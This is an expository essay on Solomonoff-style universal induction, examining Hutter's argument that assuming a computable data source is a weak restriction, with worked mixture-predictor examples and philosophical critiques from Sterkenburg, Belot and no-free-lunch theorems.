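# Is it restrictive to assume a known class of data sources? Hutter's argument from computable distributions in universal induction

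## Predicting with a class of candidate sources

Universal induction is the study of how to assign probabilities to what comes next in a sequence, given only its beginning and no knowledge of the process behind it. The field goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 averaging the predictions of all hypotheses that a computer program can express, with more weight on the simpler ones. If the process that generates the data is among the candidates in such an average, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and the expected squared error, summed over all time, is finite.

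Marcus Hutter, who extended Solomonoff's results to arbitrary collections of candidates, considers this condition weak because the collection can contain every probability distribution that a program can compute. Critics reply that computability is itself an assumption about the world, that no program can list the collection, and that its size has drawbacks. To weigh these claims, we need the theorem, and in particular the step of its proof that uses the condition.

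### The prediction problem

A source emits symbols from a finite alphabet, one at a time. The symbols might be heads and tails, or the letters of a text. Before each symbol appears, the predictor states a probability for every symbol that could come next. The source, written μ, is a probability distribution over infinite sequences: for every finite string x₁…xₙ it fixes the probability μ(x₁…xₙ) that a sequence begins with that string. The probability of the next symbol follows by division:

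μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = μ(x₁…xₜ) / μ(x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Under this definition, the symbols may depend on one another in any way, and the source may even be deterministic, giving probability 1 to a single sequence such as the binary digits of π. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) takes the binary version of this problem as the basic form of inductive learning, on the grounds that it is very general and many other learning tasks can be recoded into it.

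Predictors and sources are both probability distributions over infinite sequences, as Ryabko (2020) stresses in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. A predictor defines such a distribution because multiplying its successive forecasts along a string gives a probability for that string. Asking how well a predictor does then amounts to asking how close its distribution is to the source's.

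Prediction error is usually measured by log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that appears, its loss is −ln p. This is zero when p = 1, about 0.69 nats when p = 1/2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and arbitrarily large as p approaches zero. Merhav and Feder (1998), in their survey *Universal Prediction*, explain why log loss is central to information theory: the summed loss is the length of the ideal compressed code for the sequence, so a better forecaster is also a better compressor. Even a predictor that knew μ exactly would incur some loss on a random source, such as a series of coin tosses, so what matters is how far a predictor's loss exceeds that unavoidable amount.

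### Why some restriction is unavoidable

No predictor does well on every source. For any predictor of binary sequences, we can construct a deterministic source that always produces the symbol to which the predictor, given the sequence so far, assigns the lower probability (either symbol will do in a tie). The predictor then gives each symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least ln 2 per symbol forever, while anyone who knew the source would predict the sequence without loss. For larger alphabets, Ryabko gives the corresponding figure as the logarithm of the number of symbols. A predictor can guarantee never doing worse than this only by forecasting equal probabilities at every step, which means learning nothing from the data.

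Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, conclude that one has to restrict attention to some class of sources. Philosophers of induction make a similar point. On what Sterkenburg describes as the establishment view among Bayesians, a prior distribution expresses inductive assumptions, and any such assumptions work well in some circumstances and badly in others.

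Pierre-Simon Laplace made the restriction in a way that statisticians still follow. His question was how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for five thousand years. Laplace supposed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day and that the days are independent. In modern terms, he took the source to be a coin with some fixed but unknown bias θ. The coins form a parametric family, a class whose members differ only in the value of one or a few numbers. For this family Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses as

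(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After heads, heads, tails, heads, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/6 that the next toss is heads. After about 1.8 million sunrises, it gives a probability of about one in 1.8 million that the sun won't rise the next day. Whatever the true probability θ is, the forecasts converge to it with probability 1.

The assumption is plainly false for sunrises, which are not independent events, and Ryabko uses this example to criticize current practice. People often choose a model because it is easy to use and allows proofs of fast convergence, but those proofs don't cover cases where the model is wrong. One response is to widen the family, for instance from coins to sources whose next symbol depends on the previous k symbols. Ryabko and Hutter note that Laplace's approach extends to these finite-memory sources. Solomonoff instead dropped the parameters and required only that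 a program can compute the source.

### Averaging over the candidates

Both responses use the same construction. Fix a class 𝓜 of candidate distributions before any data arrive. Give every member ν a positive weight w_ν, with the weights summing to at most 1, and predict with the weighted average

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w_ν · ν(x₁…xₙ)

where the sum runs over all ν in 𝓜. This average is the mixture ξ. The weights are prior probabilities: Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, reads w_ν as the initial degree of belief in ν. Laplace's rule is itself a mixture, over all coins with uniform weight on θ, except that an integral takes the place of the sum.

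There are two reasons to predict with an average rather than with the single candidate that fits best so far. First, suppose the data come from a source drawn at random from 𝓜 according to the weights. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, restate the known result that no distribution then has a lower expected log loss than the mixture ξ. They use this to connect the theory with neural networks, since a sufficiently flexible network that minimizes log loss over many such sequences ends up behaving like the mixture. The second reason applies even if the source is not drawn according to the weights. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, proved that if any predictor succeeds on every source in a class, then some mixture of countably many sources from that class does too. The result holds whether success means good forecasts of the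 entire future or good next-symbol forecasts on average over time.

A class of three coins illustrates how a mixture predicts. The coins land heads with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and each starts with a weight of 1/3. After every toss, we multiply each coin's weight by its probability of producing that outcome, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The new weights are the coins' posterior probabilities, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is the average of the three heads probabilities under those weights.

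| Tosses so far | Weight of the 1/4 coin | Weight of the 1/2 coin | Weight of the 3/4 coin | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.500 |
| heads | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.583 |
| heads, heads | 1/14 | 4/14 | 9/14 | 0.643 |
| heads, heads, tails | 3/20 | 8/20 | 9/20 | 0.575 |
| heads, heads, tails, heads | 3/46 | 16/46 | 27/46 | 0.630 |

The last forecast is exactly 29/46. It is slightly below Laplace's 4/6, partly because this class contains no coin with a bias above 3/4.

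The weights in the table show how the mixture learns, but the proof that it learns makes no use of them. It rests on a simpler property, dominance. Since ξ is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of those terms:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w_ν · ν(x₁…xₙ) for every ν in 𝓜 and every string

The 3/4 coin gives the string in the last row a probability of 81/768, so by dominance the mixture gives it at least a third of that, 27/768. The mixture's actual probability is 46/768. The factor 1/3 stays the same however long the string grows.

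### The central bound

Let D_n be the total expected relative entropy over the first n symbols, and let E denote an average over the sequences that μ generates. Relative entropy is expected excess log loss, so D_n is how much more total log loss the mixture incurs, on average, than a forecaster who uses μ itself. The derivation in Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* then reduces to four lines.

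1. D_n = Σ E ln( μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / ξ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ), with t running from 1 to n. This is the definition: the expected excess loss at each step, added up.
2. D_n = E ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ). A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the one-step probabilities along a string multiply to the probability of the whole string.
3. D_n ≤ E ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / (w_μ · μ(x₁…xₙ)) ). Dominance allows the replacement of ξ by the smaller quantity w_μ · μ, which can only make the fraction larger.
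4. D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ). The two occurrences of μ cancel and leave a constant.

The third line uses realizability, the assumption that the true source μ belongs to the class 𝓜. Only members of the class have weights, so if μ is not in the class, there may be no positive w_μ to put into the inequality. The first two lines hold for any two distributions that give positive probability to the same strings, and the fourth is arithmetic. Hutter states the realizability assumption just before the proof and adds that it is not a serious constraint, since one can always choose a large enough class.

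The number n has disappeared from the right-hand side. A mixture that predicts for a million steps therefore has the same ceiling on its total excess loss as one that predicts for ten, and this already means that the excess per step must fall toward zero on average. To get from there to the forecasts themselves, Hutter uses an inequality between two ways of comparing probabilities. If y and z are two lists of probabilities for the same outcomes, each summing to 1, then

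Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ)² ≤ Σ yᵢ ln(yᵢ / zᵢ)

In the coin example, if the source is the 3/4 coin and the forecast is 29/46, as in the last row of the table, the left side is about 0.029 and the right side about 0.033. Applying the inequality at every step and averaging shows that the expected sum over all time of the squared differences between μ's and ξ's next-symbol probabilities also stays below ln(1/w_μ).

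The squared errors are non-negative and their sum has a finite expectation, so with probability 1 the sum is finite and its terms tend to zero. The mixture's forecasts therefore approach the true probabilities on every sequence that μ might generate, apart from a set of probability zero. Hutter points out that knowing only that the expected squared error tends to zero would give a weaker kind of convergence, which allows occasional large errors to continue forever on a given sequence.

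A single fixed function ξ converges to whichever member of the class is the source because different sources typically produce different sequences. The 1/4 coin comes up heads in about a quarter of its tosses and the fair coin in about half, so the data that make ξ converge to one coin rarely come from another.

### Three coins, and a fourth outside the class

If the source is one of the three coins and the coins have equal weights, the mixture's total expected excess loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the 3/4 coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads, the mixture's excess loss over those four tosses is ln(81/46), or about 0.57 nats.

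The bound also limits how often the forecasts can be badly off. With two outcomes, each squared error is counted twice, once for heads and once for tails, so the expected sum of squared errors in the probability of heads is at most half of ln 3, or about 0.55. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of tosses with such an error is below 55, even over an infinite sequence. The theorem does not restrict when those tosses occur, though with this class nearly all of them will come early.

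Now let the true bias be 0.9. The class does not contain this coin, and the third line of the derivation fails. The true source assigns a run of n heads probability 0.9ⁿ, while the mixture assigns it at most 0.75ⁿ, the highest probability under any member of the class. The ratio is at least 1.2ⁿ, which exceeds 80 million at n = 100 and grows without bound, so no fixed fraction w can make dominance hold.

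The posterior weights still settle down. They settle on the 3/4 coin, because of the three it has the smallest relative entropy from the true source:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.072 nats per toss

The same sum gives about 0.37 for the fair coin and 0.95 for the 1/4 coin. Once the 3/4 coin holds nearly all the weight, the mixture forecasts heads with a probability of about 0.75, and its excess loss stays at about 0.072 nats per toss on average, however many tosses follow. Used as a compressor, the mixture would need roughly 104,500 bits per million tosses beyond the 469,000 that the coin's randomness requires.

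The posterior weights don't reveal the problem, because they only compare the candidates with one another. After a hundred tosses with ninety heads, the 3/4 coin has about seven trillion times the weight of the fair coin. That looks like near-certainty, but a candidate can outweigh the others by this much and still be wrong.

Ryabko derives a companion to the central bound that still limits the loss in this case, because it does not require realizability. On data from any source, the mixture's expected excess loss is at most that of any member of the class plus the constant ln(1/w) for that member. For the 0.9 coin, the expected excess loss is therefore at most 0.072 nats per toss plus a one-time 1.10 nats. The usefulness of this bound depends on how good the best member is, and the best member here is mediocre.

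A larger class such as Laplace's family, which contains coins of every bias, fixes this problem because it includes the 0.9 coin. No single coin in that continuum has positive weight, so dominance with a constant factor is unavailable, but Ryabko and Hutter prove a version in which the factor shrinks slowly as the number of tosses grows. Laplace's rule gives a particular string with k heads in n tosses the probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. The probability of the same string under a coin of bias θ, divided by this number, is n + 1 times the chance that the coin produces exactly k heads in n tosses. Since that chance is at most 1, Laplace's mixture always gives the string at least 1/(n + 1) of its probability under the true coin, and its total excess loss is at most ln(n + 1). Over a thousand tosses of the 0.9 coin, that bound is about 6.9 nats, compared with a loss of about 74 for the three-coin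 mixture.

This repair also works with a countable class. Ryabko observes that the class of coins with rational biases, each given a positive weight, predicts every coin in the long run, including those with irrational bias, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any θ. A source outside the class can therefore still be predictable if the class has members close enough to it.

### Weights from program length

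The members of a class can all start with equal weight only if the class is finite, because infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to infinity. In an infinite class, some members must start with less weight than others. Solomonoff's approach gives more weight to sources with shorter computer programs.

The underlying notion is Kolmogorov complexity. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input includes a description of that machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print x and stop. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of the pattern 01 repeated a million times. This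 string has two million symbols but very low complexity, because a one-line program with a loop produces it. The first ten billion digits of π also have a short program, although they look random when judged by digit frequency. Such strings are rare. More than three quarters of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than two bits, because there are too few short programs to produce them all.

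The value of K depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. One machine can run another's programs after a fixed preamble describing the other machine, so the two values differ by at most the length of such a preamble, whatever the string. Bédard admits that this constant may be large but regards it as irrelevant for long enough strings.

For use as weights, the lengths must meet one more requirement. If every program marks its own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another, then Kraft's inequality holds: the sum of 2 to the power of minus the length, taken over all valid programs, is at most 1. The four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a small example, with 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Define K(ν), for a candidate distribution ν, as the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities ν(x₁…xₙ). Then the choice

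w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

gives every candidate a positive weight, and the weights sum to at most 1. Each additional bit of program length halves the weight. A candidate whose shortest program has 20 bits starts with about one millionth, and one that needs 30 bits with about one billionth. With these weights the bound ln(1/w_μ) becomes K(μ) ln 2.

### Degrees of computability

The word "calculates" can refer to several different abilities, and much of the later dispute depends on the differences between them. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) sets out a hierarchy in which three grades matter most.

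A function is computable, as the term is used here, if a program can calculate its value to any requested precision and then stop. Hutter calls such functions "estimable". For example, tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2 have a computable distribution. The probability of heads, heads, tails, heads is irrational, about 0.1036, but a program can calculate as many digits as requested and guarantee that each is correct.

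A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce lower bounds that converge to its value, even if we can never tell how close they are. The standard example is the halting probability Ω, the chance that a universal machine eventually stops when coin flips supply the bits of its program. We can approximate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of length ℓ stops. We cannot tell how far the total is from Ω, because a program that is still running may stop in the next second or never, and Turing proved that no general procedure can decide which. A coin whose bias is exactly Ω would therefore not be a computable source.

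A program can approximate the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) from above. It takes the length of a trivial program that contains x and prints it as the first estimate, runs all shorter programs in parallel, and lowers the estimate whenever a program shorter than the current estimate prints x. No program computes K exactly. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above one million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Since K can be approximated from above, the weights 2^(−K) can be approximated from below, which makes them lower semicomputable.

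Limit-computability is the weakest of the three grades. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can output a series of guesses that converges to its value, even if the guesses move up and down along the way. For example, the hundredth binary digit of Ω, read from the running total, may flip between 0 and 1 many times as additions carry over from later digits. It eventually stops changing, but nothing in the output shows when this has happened. Hutter notes that a limit-computable quantity lacks even the reliable lower bound that a lower semicomputable quantity has at every stage.

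Each computable distribution has at least one program that computes it. Programs are finite strings of bits, which we can list by length and then alphabetically, so there are only countably many computable distributions. We can therefore give each one a positive weight. The mixture over all of them then exists as a mathematical object and satisfies D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ) for every computable source μ.

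## Hutter's case that the assumption is weak

Hutter's claim that realizability is a weak assumption depends on this mixture over all computable distributions. The claim has four premises. First, the error bounds require only that the source belong to the class. Second, a larger class makes this requirement easier to meet. Third, the class of all computable distributions is still small enough for every member to have positive weight. Fourth, the processes that generate real data are computable. Hutter does not list these premises together, but all four appear in the papers.

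### From membership to physics

Many theorems about forecasting assume more than that the source belongs to a known class. They may also require independent observations, as Laplace's rule does, or a limited memory, or stationarity, which means that the statistics of the process do not change over time. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, makes none of these assumptions. They are unnecessary because the four-line derivation above uses only one fact about μ, its weight w_μ. The bound holds even for a source that follows one rule for its first million symbols and a different rule afterwards, as long as the source is in the class.

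A larger class is never less likely to contain the source. For example, every coin in Laplace's family is also a source with a one-symbol memory that it ignores, so assuming that the source belongs to the wider family is a weaker assumption. But each new member takes weight from the others, so Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, generally advise choosing the smallest class that will contain the source. They make an exception for universal induction, where they see essentially no conceivable hypothesis that we could disregard.

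The class can have at most countably many members. Dominance requires a positive weight for every member, and the weights sum to at most 1, so fewer than n members can have a weight above 1/n. Every positive weight is above 1/n for some whole number n, so listing the members for n = 2, 3, and so on eventually reaches each one. This rules out the class of all distributions, which is uncountable, but not the class of computable distributions, which is countable.

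Countability alone does not justify restricting the class to computable distributions. We could add the coin with bias Ω, or any other countable collection of uncomputable sources, and still give every source a positive prior weight. The earliest version of the argument bases the restriction on physics. Hutter wrote in 2001 that all valid physical theories are computable "in a probabilistic sense", and inferred that all environments are too.

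The words "in a probabilistic sense" mean that the class includes random sources, as long as their probabilities follow a computable rule. For example, nobody can compute when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but the theory of decay gives the probability that it survives for a time t as 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. A program can calculate that probability to any precision if h is a computable number.

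If all four premises hold, someone who knows nothing about the origin of a data sequence can still accept realizability. It is enough that some program computes the source's probabilities, even if they don't know the program and can't find it. Hutter calls Laplace's model of sunrises "more than questionable", but finds it plausible that some computable process governs sunrises, the weather and the stock market. Critics most directly attack the premise that nature is computable.

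### The wording from 2001 to 2011

Hutter's conclusion hardly changed over these ten years, but he kept revising his support for it. In 2001 he wrote that the assumption was "not a serious constraint" because one can always choose a sufficiently large class. Two years later, he wrote that the constraint is not serious if the class is sufficiently large. He also changed "computable" to "(semi)computable", which also admits lower semicomputable distributions, and described the physical theories as computable "to arbitrary precision". The 2003 paper also has a short discussion of sources outside the class.

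Hutter later made a more modest claim about physics. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) describes the class of computable distributions as "pretty large from a practical point of view", since it includes all of today's valid physics theories. The paper no longer draws a conclusion about all environments, and the word "today's" leaves room for a future theory that is not computable.

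In 2007 Hutter replaced the remark about today's theories with the remark that finding a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis. Rathmanner and Hutter state this thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a human could reasonably compute by following a fixed procedure. The new remark supports Hutter's case with a general principle instead of a survey of current physics. But it needs a further step, because a thesis about human calculation does not by itself establish what physical systems can do.

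Hutter (2009) treats the point as background, mentioning only in passing in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the class includes all computable probability measures. Hutter also writes there that the wider theory, which extends prediction to action, solves all conceptual problems and that "only" computational ones remain (Hutter's quotation marks).

The 2011 treatise makes the broadest claim and qualifies it the most. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the class includes "essentially any conceivable natural environment", and every physical system we know of is computable. They admit that quantum mechanics poses a difficulty because it implies truly random processes, but answer that a Turing machine with a random source can capture these too. They also call their account a slight simplification, since a formally computable task must finish in finite time and infinite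 sums may not. They quote John von Neumann's boast that, given a precise account of what a machine cannot do, he could always make a machine that does it, but concede that this is "not quite mathematically correct"; deciding which programs halt is a counterexample.

### What Solomonoff had already done

In both the 2006 and the 2007 paper, Hutter credits Solomonoff with defining and studying the average over all computable distributions in 1964, and cites the equation. In the 2003 paper, Hutter instead describes Solomonoff's proposal as an average over deterministic programs. The two descriptions are compatible because the 1964 article contains more than one construction. Hutter cites another of its equations as the source of the probability that a universal machine's output starts with a given string when coin flips supply the program.

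Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem covered binary sequences and one particular class. In 2001 Hutter extended it to any finite or countable class, with any positive weights, and to any finite alphabet. Writing each letter as a block of bits is not enough to carry the binary theorem over to larger alphabets, because a predictor of letters has to forecast the whole block before seeing any of it, while a predictor of bits sees the first bit before forecasting the second.

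The 2001 paper only outlines an extension to other measures of error, and the 2003 paper states it for any bounded loss. Its example is a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella costs 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, and the sunglasses cost 0 and 1. With these losses we should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8, so the best decision can go against the likelier weather. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows μ and always decides optimally. Someone who decides by the mixture loses at most

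2D_n + 2√(L · D_n)

more than this. If μ has a program of 20 bits, D_n is at most 13.9. With L = 10,000 the excess is then at most about 770, or 7.7 percent, and with L = 1,000,000 it is at most about 7,500, or 0.75 percent. The bound needs no new assumption about the source, so if realizability is a weak assumption for forecasts, it is equally weak for decisions of this kind, where the action does not affect what happens next.

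### Ravens and the zero prior

Hutter also argues that the large class can do things that a parametric family cannot, such as learn that a law holds without exception. The example, which first appears in the 2006 paper, is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Let θ be the fraction of ravens that are black, and suppose that we observe ravens at random and start with Laplace's uniform prior. The hypothesis is then θ = 1, and the uniform prior gives any single value of θ a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by other factors, so the posterior probability is also zero, however many black ravens we have seen.

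Since nobody can observe θ, we might prefer to state the hypothesis as a prediction that every raven we ever see will be black. The result is the same:

1. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is the integral of θⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1).
2. After n black ravens, the probability that the next k are black too is therefore (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).
3. For any fixed n, this falls to zero as k grows without limit.

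After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next ten are all black is 0.99. For the next thousand it is 0.50, and for all future ravens it is 0.

The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed that it is enough to consider a finite population. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that if there are a million ravens and we have seen a thousand, all black, the probability that the rest are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 percent. We would then be almost certain that a raven of another color exists, even though we had never seen one.

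The solution is to give the point θ = 1 its own prior weight. Suppose it gets half of the prior and the other half remains uniform. The probability of n black ravens is then 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)). The posterior probability that all ravens are black is the point's contribution, 1/2, divided by this total, which equals (n + 1)/(n + 2).

| Black ravens seen, and no others | Uniform prior: next 1,000 all black | Uniform prior: all ravens black | Half the weight on θ = 1: all ravens black |
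|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999999 |

The new prior also improves the forecasts. After a thousand black ravens, the chance that the next raven has another color is about one in a thousand under Laplace's rule and about one in a million under the new prior. Over a million black ravens, the new prior reduces the total log loss from 13.8 nats to less than 0.7. If a raven of another color turns up, the point θ = 1 loses all its weight and the forecasts return to Laplace's.

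A prior with extra weight at 1 favors one law. Hutter notes that 0, 1/2 and 1/6 should also get extra weight, since people ask whether a coin or a die is fair, and Rathmanner and Hutter add that an irrational value such as 1/π is also reasonable. Any choice of which values to include will look arbitrary. Hutter's solution is to give every computable θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)), so that simple values get the most weight and uncomputable ones get none.

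Point weights also avoid an oddity of uniform priors, whose predictions depend on how we group the outcomes. Suppose we record ravens as black, white or colored, instead of just black or not black, and spread the prior evenly over the possible proportions of the three. The implied prior density for the black fraction θ is then 2(1 − θ), which favors other colors. After 100 black ravens, the chance that the next one is not black is 2/103, nearly double the 1/102 from a uniform prior with two categories. Hutter shows that the weights 2^(−K(θ)) keep their values under such regroupings, up to a constant factor.

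This still assumes that we sample ravens independently, and ornithologists don't sample them that way. Using the class of all computable distributions removes that assumption too. Rathmanner and Hutter show that for any computable source that never produces a non-black raven, the probability the universal predictor assigns to one never appearing tends to 1, with probability 1.

One could object that science can manage without exceptionless laws. Under the uniform prior, the hypothesis that at least 99 percent of ravens are black reaches a probability of 0.99996 after a thousand black ravens, which is good enough for most purposes. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that we would still have to decide how to treat the sentence "all ravens are black". We could either give it probability zero, which means being certain that there are exceptions, or ban such sentences from the language. The reply is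 fair, but the gain comes more from the point weights than from the size of the class. A statistician who suspects an exceptionless law can add a single point to Laplace's family, as in the table, and get most of the benefit. The main advantage of the large class is that the statistician doesn't have to guess in advance which points to add.

### Theories that nobody has formulated yet

The large class also contains theories that no one has thought of yet. Hutter's example is the orbit of Mercury, whose perihelion, the point closest to the sun, advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century before Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915.

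Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it is awkward for a Bayesian with a small class. General relativity was not among the candidates, so it had no weight, and adding it means choosing a weight after the data are in. If the Bayesian uses their present degree of belief, Mercury's perihelion has already influenced it, and updating on the perihelion would count the same evidence twice. The alternative is to ask how strongly they would have believed the theory if nobody had known about the perihelion, which is hard to answer. They may also suspect that someone built the new theory to fit the old data.

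In the universal class, general relativity had the weight 2^(−K) all along, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. This weight doesn't depend on what astronomers knew or when, so Mercury's perihelion can count as evidence in the ordinary way. The weights of the older theories don't change.

A theory that merely copies the data needs a long program, which gives it a low starting weight. Suppose the record of Mercury's positions is 1,000 bits long. A theory that contains the whole record gives it probability 1, but its program has about 1,000 bits, so its starting weight is about 2^(−1000). A theory with a 300-bit program starts with a weight of about 2^(−300). If it gives the record a probability of 2^(−400), its weight times probability is about 2^(−700), which is 2^300 times the copy's. Rathmanner and Hutter's example is the epicycles that Greek astronomers added to save their earth-centered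 model, which Copernicus replaced with a more elegant one. Kepler would have been a better example, since Copernicus kept the circles and used epicycles too.

But nobody can calculate K for general relativity, because no program computes K. Working scientists consider a handful of theories, and they do have to add new ones. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that any practical approximation will cover only part of the class. They see no problem in this, since a new theory receives the weight it would have had from the start. That works only if we know the weight. Since programs can approximate K only from above, someone may later find a shorter program for general relativity, and its weight would then have to rise after the data have been observed. Hutter wrote in 2006 and 2007 that updating the class is unnecessary "at least theoretically", which allows for this gap.

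## The case that computability is still a restrictive assumption

The philosopher Colin Howson ended a book on the problem of induction by agreeing with Hume that nothing justifies, in any absolute sense, our belief that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Universal Prediction: A Philosophical Investigation*, sets out the reasoning. Bayes' rule lets us draw sound conclusions from a prior, but it does not supply the prior. Anyone who gives some hypotheses positive weight gives others none, and no further argument can justify that choice. Every prior therefore carries restrictive assumptions, and on Howson's view no class can contain everything that might be true.

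Howson and Sterkenburg count "computable" among these assumptions. Sterkenburg grants that the class of computable distributions is very general, but calling it universal means holding that we will only ever meet computably generated sequences, a stance Sterkenburg finds "hard to evaluate". Sterkenburg also argues in the thesis that any particular grade of computability would look like an arbitrary limit on what could be true. The statistician Mark Schervish wrote more bluntly in 1985 that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

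Hutter's own argument about ravens applies to the computability assumption. Under Laplace's uniform prior, an exceptionless law such as "all ravens are black" starts with probability zero and stays there. The same happens to the hypothesis that the source is uncomputable when the prior covers only computable sources. A defender can correctly answer that no finite record could support this hypothesis, because every finite string has a program that prints it, but for the same reason no finite record can rule it out.

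The convergence theorem doesn't help justify the assumption either. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines a common argument that it does: Solomonoff's predictor prefers simple continuations, the theorem proves this predictor reliable, and so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. In terms of mixtures, the theorem is that a predictor that gives weight to every source in a class is reliable if the data come from one of them. The theorem also holds for the class of three coins, and nobody takes that as evidence that real coins have one of those three biases.

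### How many sources the class leaves out

The computable distributions are countable and the set of all distributions is not, so the class omits almost all of them. This objection is weak on its own, because any class whose members all have positive weight is countable and therefore has the same gap. A mixture over a countable class can also learn to predict uncountably many sources. For example, a mixture over coins with rational biases can learn to predict a coin with any bias. How restrictive a class is therefore depends on how many sources a predictor can learn, including those outside the class.

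*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) addresses that question. Belot compares the set of sources a forecaster learns with the set it fails on by topology rather than cardinality, because both sets are uncountable for every forecaster that avoids probabilities of zero. An approximate description of a source fixes the probabilities of finitely many strings within some tolerance. A set of sources is nowhere dense if any such description can be refined until no member of the set fits it. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and mathematicians usually regard its members as exceptional. For sets of sequences, meagreness can also be defined by a game in which two players take turns adding symbols to a string forever. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the resulting sequence out of it.

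Belot proves that the sources any given forecaster can learn form a meagre set, even by a lenient standard. The forecasts only have to approach the true next-symbol probabilities, with probability 1, and may go on making large errors as long as these become vanishingly rare. The proof takes an arbitrary approximate description of a source and extends it so that the forecaster does badly:

1. After each possible history, give probability 9/10 to the symbol that the forecaster considers less likely. The forecaster gives that symbol at most 1/2, so its error is at least 0.4.
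2. Keep the tolerance small enough that the error is still at least 0.2 for every source that fits the extended description.
3. Continue until the forecaster has made such errors at more than half of all steps so far, and then for as many further steps as desired.

Since every description has such an extension, the sources on which the forecaster does not fail form a meagre set. The theorem also applies to uncomputable forecasters, including the mixture over all computable distributions (with its weights scaled to sum to 1). That mixture learns every computable source but fails on all sources outside some meagre set.

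The 9/10 rule also defines a rival forecaster, which Belot calls an evil twin. Its forecasts always differ from the original's by at least 0.4, so at every step at least one of the two is wrong by 0.2 or more. The two therefore cannot both learn the same source. Belot concludes that adopting a method of learning is "a bet about what the world is like".

But a meagre set can have high probability. The sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot also notes that the results for distributions depend on a topology that is natural but not the only reasonable choice. The theorem refutes the idea that some predictor is universal without qualification. It doesn't establish how likely a particular weather record or stock price is to come from a source that the mixture can't learn. That would require a probability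 distribution over the possible data, and the best-known no-free-lunch theorems assume one.

### The no-free-lunch dispute

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. Schaffer called his a "conservation law for generalization performance". In one version, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) discuss in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, every learning algorithm has a given level of error in the same number of situations as every other algorithm.

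Any rule that guesses each bit of a three-bit string from the bits before it will make no errors on one of the eight possible strings, one error on three of them, two errors on another three, and three errors on the last. These counts are the same for every rule because the rule and the sequence of right and wrong guesses together determine the string. Each of the eight possible sequences of guesses therefore corresponds to exactly one string. If all eight strings are equally likely, a rule that predicts patterns will continue does no better on average than one that predicts they will break.

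Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the theorems treat random data as no less likely than structured data, which they consider absurd for any real situation. Solomonoff's construction expresses this reply mathematically. It gives a universal machine a stream of fair coin flips as its program. Programs of the same length are then equally likely, but some outputs are far more likely than others. The probability that the output starts with a given string is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the minimal inputs that produce it, where ℓ is the length of the input. If a 100-bit program prints a million zeros, those zeros have a probability of at least 2^(−100), compared with 2^(−1,000,000) if all strings of that length were equally likely.

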